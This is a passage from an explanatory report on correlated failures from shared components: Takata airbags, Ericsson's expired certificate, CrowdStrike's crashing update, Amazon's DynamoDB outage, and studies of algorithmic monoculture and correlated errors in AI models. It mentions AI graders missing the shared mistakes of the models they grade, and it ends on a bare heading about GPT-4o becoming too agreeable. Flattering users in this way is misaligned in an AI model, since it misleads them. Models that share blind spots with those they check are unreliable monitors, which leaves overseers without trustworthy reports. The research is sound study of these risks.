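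This answers Geer and colleagues well if the danger is an attacker taking over thousands of computers, but less well if the danger is that they all stop. Randomisation typically makes an attacked program crash instead of giving the attacker control, so an attack could still crash the same program on every computer at once. Birman and Schneider acknowledged this, and noted that the armed forces need their systems to stay available in combat.

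Randomisation also doesn't help when the weakness is in the design that all the copies follow. Birman and Schneider described successful standards as a form of monoculture for this reason. The car network CAN, for example, doesn't identify who sent a message. Two chipmakers can write entirely different programs and arrange their memory at random, but if both follow the original specification, both chips will accept the same forged message.

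## Shared failures in cars, phone networks and cloud services

The calculations above treated a shared component as either failing or not failing in a given year, but how quickly the failures arrive also matters. Takata's airbags have killed people one at a time over many years, while a fault in Ericsson's software cut off mobile customers in Britain and Japan on the same day.

### Takata's airbag inflators

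An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant that burns in a crash to fill the bag with gas. US regulators traced the defect in Takata's inflators to the use of ammonium nitrate as the propellant without a chemical drying agent, according to Consumer Reports' *Takata Airbag Recall*. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, long exposure to humidity and large temperature changes breaks this propellant down. It then burns too quickly, and in extreme cases the pressure bursts the canister and fires pieces of metal at people in the car.

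Nineteen carmakers have recalled about 67 million of these airbags in the United States. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 lists 28 confirmed American deaths and at least 400 reported injuries. The worldwide recall covers more than 100 million inflators, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

All these cars could fail in the same way, but they didn't fail at the same time. An inflator ruptured only if it had decayed and the car crashed, and inflators decayed faster in Florida than in Minnesota. This gave carmakers time to replace most of the inflators before they could hurt anyone, but it also made the danger harder to notice. Nine of the first 11 people killed in the United States were in cars made by Honda, so other carmakers had few deaths in their own cars to investigate.

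Takata also hid the problem, and in February 2017 it pleaded guilty to deceiving carmakers about the safety of its airbags. The carmakers have disputed separate accusations that they knowingly installed defective ones. Some resisted recalls after regulators had identified the danger. General Motors argued for four years that its inflators differed enough from the others to be safe, and had to recall 5.9 million vehicles when NHTSA rejected the argument in November 2020.

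Sharing a supplier also slowed the repair, because many manufacturers needed replacement inflators at the same time and there weren't enough. NHTSA made them start with the oldest cars in the hottest and most humid places. Some carmakers fitted new Takata inflators of the same defective type as a stopgap, since fresh propellant is less dangerous than old. They then had to replace those too. In June 2016, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi, Toyota and Volkswagen were still selling some new cars with inflators that they would have to recall by 2018.

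By November 2014 carmakers had repaired only about 6% of the almost 8 million cars recalled for faulty air bags, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Three years later they had replaced 43% of the faulty inflators, according to Krisher's *Report Shows Takata Recall Still Moving Slowly*. None of the 12 manufacturers with cars in the most dangerous groups met the target of repairing all of those cars by the end of 2017, according to NHTSA.

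The recall kept growing as carmakers replaced inflators. In December 2018 they still had to replace 16.7 million of 50 million inflators, according to Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) records another 7.5 million repairs in 2019. The recall expanded by about 6 million inflators that year, so the number left to replace fell by only about 1.5 million.

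Later the main difficulty was finding the owners. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), by the recall's independent monitor, describes this problem. Once carmakers had repaired about 60% of the vehicles, the registration records for roughly half of the rest were wrong. Between 20% and 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars changed every year. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of one 2002 Accord, recalled in 2011, before the car's inflator ruptured in a fatal crash in Kentucky.

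The results were good compared with other recalls. Carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators by December 2020, and Buretta notes that most recalls of similarly old cars never reach 60%. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the average for all vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 at 65.8%. Alarming warnings seem to raise repair rates. According to NHTSA, the rate for 2006 Ford Rangers rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018, after Ford told owners to stop driving them.

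Consumer Reports now gives a repair rate of 91%, which leaves about 6 million airbags unrepaired. It also cites the vehicle-history company CARFAX, which counted 4.8 million unrepaired vehicles in July 2026. The two figures are compatible because some cars have two faulty airbags. CARFAX had counted 5.7 million vehicles in April 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Repairs explain only part of that fall. Dealership Guy, a news site for car dealers, reports that owners scrap about 4.5% of American vehicles each year. At that rate, scrapping would account for about a third of the fall since April 2025, and probably more, because the recalled cars are older than average.

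### Ericsson's expired certificate

Mobile networks need software that tracks phones as they move and manages their data connections. O2, one of Britain's largest mobile operators, bought this software from Ericsson. It contained a security certificate, a digital document that programs use to establish trust and that expires on a fixed date. Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the software itself, so nobody at O2 could see in the settings that it was about to expire.

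A certificate in O2's Ericsson software expired at 04:30 on 6 December 2018. The software failed, and O2's customers lost mobile data. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated, and its *O2 network outage* (2019) reports that O2's incident team was at work by 04:50 but that O2 and Ericsson needed around 12 hours to find a successful fix.

They then had to restore service in stages, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network. The older 2G and 3G data services were back by 21:30. 4G began to return at 23:30 and was fully restored at 03:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that used its network. At times some people also couldn't make calls or receive texts.

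The same certificate expired in other countries at the same moment. In Japan, SoftBank lost 4G service on roughly 30 million lines for about four and a half hours. SoftBank said the software had failed at operators in 11 countries. It restored its service by going back to an older version of the software.

British law required O2 to take all appropriate steps, so far as possible, to keep its network available. Ofcom stressed that this duty still applied when O2 bought software from another company, but found that O2 had complied. O2 had a contract that covered testing, and Ofcom considered O2's tests robust, but nobody had told O2 about the certificate and the tests weren't designed to find such an error. Ofcom concluded that further steps to detect the fault beforehand would not have been "technically and/or commercially feasible".

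That conclusion is fair to O2, although a test with the clock set to a later date could have exposed the fault. O2 had no particular reason to run that test, whereas Ericsson could have searched its own code for certificates. The operator had the legal duty even though the supplier had the information, which is one reason some newer laws put critical suppliers under direct supervision.

In response, Ofcom now expects operators to get specific assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates, and evidence that suppliers of critical software have tested this carefully. This should prevent a repeat of the accident, but it will do less to prevent other kinds of hidden fault, because operators have to know what to ask about.

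### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that organisations install on their computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process so that it can detect malicious programs. A memory error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but a similar error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

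CrowdStrike sends Falcon frequent updates with rules for recognising new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates went wrong:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields of information, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates used rules that accepted anything in the twenty-first field. The program therefore never had to read it, and nothing went wrong.
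3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the twenty-first field. The program tried to read a twenty-first item from a list of 20, reached memory outside the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's checking program passed the new rule. But the checker relied on the same definition as the rule, so it also assumed there would be 21 fields.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. On those that had, Falcon loaded the faulty file each time they restarted and crashed Windows, usually before the computer could download the corrected version. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For many of the rest, somebody had to start the computer in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often needed a separate recovery key for each machine.

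Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Even so, the crashes did a lot of damage because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, hospitals and other large organisations. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers connecting to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its previous level. That number typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was essentially complete.

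### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Its database service, DynamoDB, stores data for customers and for many of Amazon's own services. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it looks up the service's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Amazon has to change these addresses often as it adds and removes equipment, so it automated the updates.

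One program writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy breaks down. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of these copies interfered with each other in the company's Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
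2. Meanwhile another copy put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy finally reached DynamoDB's record and overwrote the newer plan with its own. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The other copy deleted the old plan, although it was now in use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs happen to finish. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair. Running three copies protected Amazon if one broke down, but this accident could only happen with more than one copy running.

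DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services had problems for about 12 more hours.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, was among the slowest to recover. Its management system depends on DynamoDB to check in with every physical server every few minutes. Overnight, these connections lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many connections to re-establish that its attempts timed out and it had to start again. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new requests, restarted parts of the system and restored the connections by 5:28 a.m.

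That left a backlog of network settings for newly started virtual computers. Amazon's automatic health checks found some of these computers weren't responding properly and removed working equipment from service. Engineers eventually turned off part of the automation to return the equipment to service.

Virtual computers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies. But using another region wasn't a complete defence. For about an hour and a half, some customers had trouble signing in to Amazon's control panel even outside Northern Virginia, and for almost three hours customers couldn't open support cases.

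Amazon's account of the outage doesn't give the number of companies affected, but users of the outage-tracking site Downdetector reported problems with more than 1,000, including Snapchat and Lloyds Bank. Many of these companies had never chosen to depend on Amazon's address software. Some may have used Amazon only through another supplier, as can happen when a company uses a hosted AI model.

### When staged release helps

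In a *staged release*, a supplier sends an update to a few users first and checks for problems before sending it to more. CrowdStrike had not done this with the kind of update that failed in July 2024. Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but they still received the new detection rules.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these rules in stages. A rule that passes a small trial goes to successively larger groups of computers. The company waits between groups to collect data and can reverse the update if something goes wrong. Customers can also decide when and where to install the rules.

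If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the delay gives attackers more time, as slow patches do. A sensible supplier might wait a few hours for an urgent rule and several days for a routine one. Even a few hours would probably have been enough in July 2024, because the faulty rule crashed computers almost at once.

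Staged release works less well when a fault takes longer to appear. SoftBank had been using Ericsson's software for about nine months before the certificate expired. Takata's inflators decayed over years, so a trial in a few thousand new cars would have looked fine. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced an outage in November 2026 to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy over the summer.

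Suppliers can limit such faults in other ways. Ericsson could have given each operator's copy a different expiry date, so that one network would probably have failed first and alerted the other operators. Amazon already divides its cloud into regions, which kept most of the damage in Northern Virginia. It later turned off the faulty address automation worldwide, which suggests that the same accident could have happened elsewhere. Airbag inflators could have been tested by artificially ageing samples with heat and humidity, with someone other than Takata reporting the results.

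### Comparing the four failures

| | Takata | Ericsson | CrowdStrike | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash, after years of heat and humidity | A date | An update | Unusual timing between two programs |
| Speed | One car at a time, over many years | Immediate in every affected network | Within 78 minutes | Immediate for the database, then hours for other services |
| Firms affected | 19 vehicle manufacturers in the US | Operators in 11 countries, according to SoftBank | No reliable count; 8.5 million computers | More than 1,000, according to user reports |
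| Repair time | More than 12 years so far | Almost 23 hours at O2 | About 10 days for nearly all computers | Under 3 hours for the database, over 14 for most services |
| Who could have seen the fault | Takata, which deceived its customers; carmakers with their own ageing tests | Ericsson | CrowdStrike | Amazon, though only by testing rare timings |

Amazon, which ran the failed component itself, repaired it fastest, and carmakers took longest, consistent with the earlier comparison of inflators with hosted programs. CrowdStrike could update its customers' computers only while they were working, so the crash also disabled the usual means of repair.

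The deadliest of these failures was a slow one. Takata's inflators never failed in thousands of cars on a single day, but they are the only one of these components with a confirmed count of deaths. The variance formula in the previous section would give a low correlation for inflator ruptures in any one week, but that correlation would be a poor guide to how many people the defect would eventually kill. The death toll depended much more on the number of faulty inflators and how long they stayed in cars.

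In all four cases, adopters were badly placed to find the fault, but they could still limit the damage. An airline with a few check-in computers that didn't run CrowdStrike could have kept some queues moving. O2 might have kept some customers online by using a second supplier's software in part of its network, though this would have been expensive. Both companies could have taken these precautions knowing only that the component might fail.

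### Seven outages in one week

Failures can also come close together without sharing a cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026 seven large American organisations had outages:

| Date | Organisation | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours |
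| 16 November | United Airlines | An internal system, which delayed departures |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Internal systems, which delayed payments |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information |

Grantham-Philips and her colleagues found several different explanations for the outages, including a defective network fix at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and an internal update at Apple. Many people online suspected a connection, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

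Some clusters of outages are bound to happen by chance. If an average week brought two independent outages large enough to make national news, about one week in 220 would bring seven or more, or roughly one every four years. The real rate is unknown, and it also depends on what reporters are looking for. After flights had stopped across the country, a sign-in problem on a hotel's website was more newsworthy than it would have been a month earlier.

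Some of the failures may still have been loosely connected. In October AI had helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to this work, saying that some systems had not restarted as expected. The NSA said the outage happened during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, a shared component contributed to that outage because of the rush to fix it, not because of an attack. His account is not evidence about what caused the failures at Apple or United.

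The evidence for a common cause was much stronger in the Ericsson case. Operators thousands of miles apart were running the same software, which failed when its certificate expired. If investigators had known only that two phone networks went down on the same day, they would have had reason to look for a shared component but no proof of one.

### Accidents that a shared part prevents

These four cases can't show whether sharing components makes people less safe overall. They are well known because something went wrong. When a good airbag protects a driver or a security program blocks an attack, there is usually no investigation and often no public record.

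Takata's airbags illustrate this too. NHTSA advises owners not to disable a recalled airbag while they wait for a repair, because it is still much more likely to protect them than to hurt them. For certain high-risk cars, it advises owners not to drive at all. NHTSA has estimated that frontal airbags of all makes saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. Nobody knows how many of those airbags had Takata inflators, but Takata was a major supplier, so its products could well have saved far more people than the 28 its inflators killed.

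The lives these airbags saved don't excuse the defect, because carmakers could have saved the same people with a safer propellant and without killing others. A shared component should therefore be compared with the components that adopters would otherwise have used, but there is little evidence about those.

The same difficulty affects software. Suppose 100 firms share a service that fails once in ten years and stops them all for 20 hours, a total of 2,000 lost hours. If each firm had built its own service and lost five hours a year, the total over the same ten years would have been 5,000 hours. The shared failure would be widely reported, while most of the small ones would not. Someone who counted only the well-known outages would conclude that the shared service was less reliable, although it had lost 60% fewer hours.

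The firms might still prefer separate services if losing all 100 at once does disproportionate harm. To decide, they would need records of small failures as well as large ones. Ofcom requires phone companies to report significant outages, and these reports are a better basis for such comparisons than news reports, but they leave out smaller incidents. Records for security software are worse, because a company that blocks an attack rarely knows how much damage the attack would have done.

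## Whether products built on the same AI models make the same mistakes

An AI model can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of products. This is harder to notice than an outage because the products keep working and each adopter sees only its own share of the mistakes. Much of the research on this concerns hiring, where an applicant could be turned down everywhere because every employer's software ranks people the same way.

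### Two firms and one better algorithm

A monoculture can do harm even without a malfunction. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to switch to the same more accurate algorithm, and both hire weaker candidates as a result.

In a simplified version, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm has a manager who misses Ana's talent 20% of the time and then ranks her last, and the two managers make their mistakes independently. A vendor offers both firms the same algorithm, which ranks Ana last only 10% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

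If both firms rely on their managers, they lose Ana only when both managers overlook her, which happens 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they lose her 10% of the time, because they get the same list and make the same mistake.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring Ana:

| This firm uses | The other firm uses its manager | The other firm uses the algorithm |
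|---|---|---|
| Its manager | 48% | 44% |
| The algorithm | 54% | 45% |

So both firms switch, and each firm's chance falls from 48% to 45%. This happens only if the algorithm is moderately better than the managers. If it ranked Ana last 3% of the time, both firms would gain by using it. If it ranked her last 15% of the time, one firm would do better to keep its manager.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate the managers are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's top applicant is better, on average, than its second. The other is that a firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions. In another, sharing the algorithm makes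 no difference, and in some cases with 15 applicants it helps.

The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another example gave a loss of about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examined how large the loss can get in a closely related model and reported a reassuring result. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a related proof that firms choosing freely can lose at most half of the best possible total, but they expect the loss to be much smaller outside contrived cases.

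### Early experiments

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether models that share components tend to fail the same people. Its measure divides the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed independently. For example, two models that each fail 10% of people would both fail the same 1% if their failures were independent. If they both fail the same 3%, the measure is 3.

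The researchers first trained simple models on German credit records and American census data to predict things such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one set-up, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from its own random sample of the same population. The models were about as accurate either way, but their failures usually coincided more when they shared records. A company that checked only its own model's accuracy would have missed this. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial discrimination could have missed it too.

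Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on whether models failed together. In one experiment, models had to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suspected that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small photo collection, and that CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

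Failures also coincided more when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. The experiments didn't test adding instructions to a model, but by analogy, products that do only that, like the carmaker's assistant described earlier, may share more mistakes than products that fine-tune it.

A year later, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked at systems already in use and found cases that every available system got wrong. Improving individual systems mostly didn't help with these cases. Comparisons with dermatologists suggested that the difficulty of the cases explained only part of the shared failures. The systems in both studies are now old, so the studies are better evidence that shared failures can happen than of how often they happen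 today.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of newer models. It uses the answers that hundreds of models gave to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one published by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's HELM project. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

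| Test set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten possible answers and the HELM questions had four. Every pair of models in the Hugging Face set and 97.5% of the pairs in HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

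In HELM, buying models from different companies reduced agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues' analysis predicts that two models from different companies would pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, instead of 60%, if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the Hugging Face set, sharing a company or a basic design had a larger effect than in HELM, with each raising agreement by about seven or eight points.

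In HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. A firm that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such unusually close agreement suggests, but doesn't prove, that they may share a component that customers don't know about.

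Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used a different measure, which accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer.

Shared mistakes affect safety testing because companies often use one model to grade another. If both make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a grader that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

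Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job advertisements. Twenty firms were recruiting for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interviews. Using a variety of models therefore helped a lot, but it still left out far more people than independent rankings would have. Some of the 20% who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, which a random ranking ignores. The newest models in this simulation date from 2024. If it is still true that more accurate models agree with each other more, today's models would leave out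 more people.

### Four million real applications

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its database. The models often differed, but 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect a person's applications to several employers. In 42 cases, different employers used the same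 model, so an applicant to both would have got an identical score.

On average, the models didn't recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. No recommendation went to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found that many more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected if rejections were independent.

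It is harder to say how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Separate employers who judged applicants well would also reject the same weak ones, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, and in which rejections looked independent. But the researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing. With no weaker applicants to reject, one would expect employers' rejections to look independent, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shared vendor matters.

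When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, but applicants still had to find the right employers. In a simulation where people applied for positions similar to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

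### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the two test sets that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg worked on both papers.) They estimated each item's difficulty with a statistical method used in designing exams, and measured how much agreement difficulty did not explain. In HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. In the Hugging Face set, some remained, and it seemed to depend on the models' developers and families.

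However, the method must estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify questions in that blind spot as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. They found hardly any correlation between them when they analysed them alone, but the correlation became visible when they added models from other companies. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the HELM models are independent or too similar for the method to detect a monoculture. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

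The reanalysis also treats each possible answer as a separate item, so a wrong answer that attracts nearly all the models counts as a difficult item. Such shared errors are very close to what Kim and colleagues were trying to measure. The reanalysis shows that agreement on a test is weak evidence about what caused the agreement, but it doesn't show that products fail separately.

When two chatbots give a patient the same wrong advice, the harm is the same whether the models share a flaw or the question is hard. The cause matters more when a clinic is choosing a remedy. A second supplier's model could catch a mistake that only the clinic's model family makes, but if the question is hard for all models, the clinic needs a doctor or information that the models don't have.

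### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

Raghavan, who helped to prove the original theorem, now thinks critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. When firms share an algorithm, an applicant whom one firm rejects faces the same ranking at the next, but may well be hired by a later firm as higher-ranked applicants take jobs.

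Hedden and Raghavan check this using an example with three applicants and two jobs. One shared algorithm could rank the applicants in six ways, and a given applicant gets no job in two of them. Two separate algorithms could produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the same applicant gets no job in 12 of them. If all rankings are equally likely, the applicant's chance of getting no job is one in three in both cases.

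Kim and colleagues' 20% figure is for interviews, so it doesn't contradict this. They also simulated a market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. When all the firms used one model, successful applicants got employers they liked better, because the people it ranked highest had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked people at random. The shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with the time to apply everywhere. Firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

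The argument about fixed numbers is sound, but it leaves out some harms. Sending 25 applications takes longer than sending ten, even if the same number of people eventually find work. A shared algorithm could also leave the same people unemployed year after year, though nobody has good evidence yet on whether it would. Hedden and Raghavan doubt it, because a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and separate algorithms might also keep choosing the same people.

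They also suggest that using one algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because its ranking leads directly to the outcome. The pymetrics records partly support this. American regulators commonly look more closely if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Every racial group passed this test in pymetrics's pooled results. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions had received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. They could find this because one company held all the records, but the company's own researchers had published only pooled results, which hid the problem.

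Hedden and Raghavan's most practical suggestion is to combine algorithms. In Ana's case, a ranking could draw on the two managers and the algorithm, and put her first if any of them did. If all three made their mistakes independently, this ranking would miss her only 0.4% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared ranking that averaged many independent estimates chose better people than separate rankings did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. But somebody has to produce all those estimates, and if the managers still have to assess every applicant, the firms save much less by using an algorithm. Combining algorithms also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

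Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If everybody relies on the same information and an applicant looks unpromising at first, nobody may ever give that person a chance to prove otherwise. In their simulations, separate groups, each with its own information, did discover good options more reliably than a monoculture. Combining the groups' information removed much of the monoculture's disadvantage in hiring.

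Their defence of monoculture works best when the number of things to hand out is fixed and each person can take only one. Jobs and university places fit this description well, and they think loans roughly fit it too. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

For most safety failures, the total number of mistakes isn't fixed, so the number of people affected can rise with the number of products that share a weakness. Suppose ten clinics use models that all overlook the same rare disease. All ten can miss it, and a patient who asks for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer. If only one clinic's model had this weakness, the other nine could diagnose the disease without leaving anyone else undiagnosed. The same is true of wrong dates, insecure code and instructions for making poisons.

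### Why separate models err alike

The simplest reason products built on the same AI models make the same mistakes is that they learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse what happens when a small group is missing from that data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career. A data set of 1,000 qualified applicants chosen at random has a 37% chance of including nobody with such a career. Ten firms that train their models on this data set could then all reject the same good applicant, because the data contains no evidence in the applicant's favour. If each firm had collected its own random sample of 1,000, the chance that all ten samples lacked such a person would be about one in 22,000.

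Training again on the same data helps only with some mistakes. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, and another run may well avoid a mistake caused by it. But if the data lacks the necessary examples, every run is likely to fail. More data helps in that case. If a group makes up one in 1,000 records, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing it, compared with 0.7% for a sample of 5,000.

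Commercial models learn from far more text than this, but they share much of it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, points out that all the major language models train on large parts of the public internet. Their makers also use similar designs and similar methods of adjusting a model based on people's ratings of its answers. Spiro doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, passes on mistakes more directly. The new model learns the old one's mistakes along with its correct answers, since the training data doesn't mark which are which. In the earlier example, the bank might switch suppliers to get rid of the date problem and still have it, because the new supplier distilled its model from the old supplier's. The bank would probably have no way of knowing this. Kim and colleagues looked at company, design,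 size and accuracy, so their results can't show how much of the agreement comes from distillation.

### Do the models' errors reach human forecasts?

If people ask AI models for advice, the models' mistakes could spread to decisions that people still make themselves. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. A forecast's error was the probability the model gave minus the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

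The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts would cut the variance of the error by two thirds if their errors were independent, but by only about 15% at a correlation of 0.77. Someone who asks all three models therefore learns little more than they would from one.

Correlated errors can arise without a strong shared bias, however, because surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had copied the other or leaned towards "yes" or "no". Jo and colleagues found the same difficulty with exam questions. The models did share a tendency to overestimate how often the answer would be "yes".

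Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, the human forecasts were slightly closer to what the models would later predict. But the models' predictions also tended to point towards the true answer, so people could have moved in the same direction by following the news. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

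The test was too small to rule out an effect. It had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size Spiro estimated, and a reliable answer would require about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also unlikely to copy a chatbot, because they were much more accurate than any of the three models.

A final comparison measured whether people and models misjudged the same subjects most. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models picked up existing human biases from their training data. With only five subjects, and only 60 questions from the later period, the result could easily be due to chance.

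## Faults that reach many products through an AI supplier

An assistant can start giving worse answers long after its adopter tested it if the supplier changes something. The bank, the clinic and the carmaker in the earlier example could then share a fault that none of them caused. An outage could also leave them without the assistant for an hour, or an attacker could get into their systems through the software that connects it to other programs.

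### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

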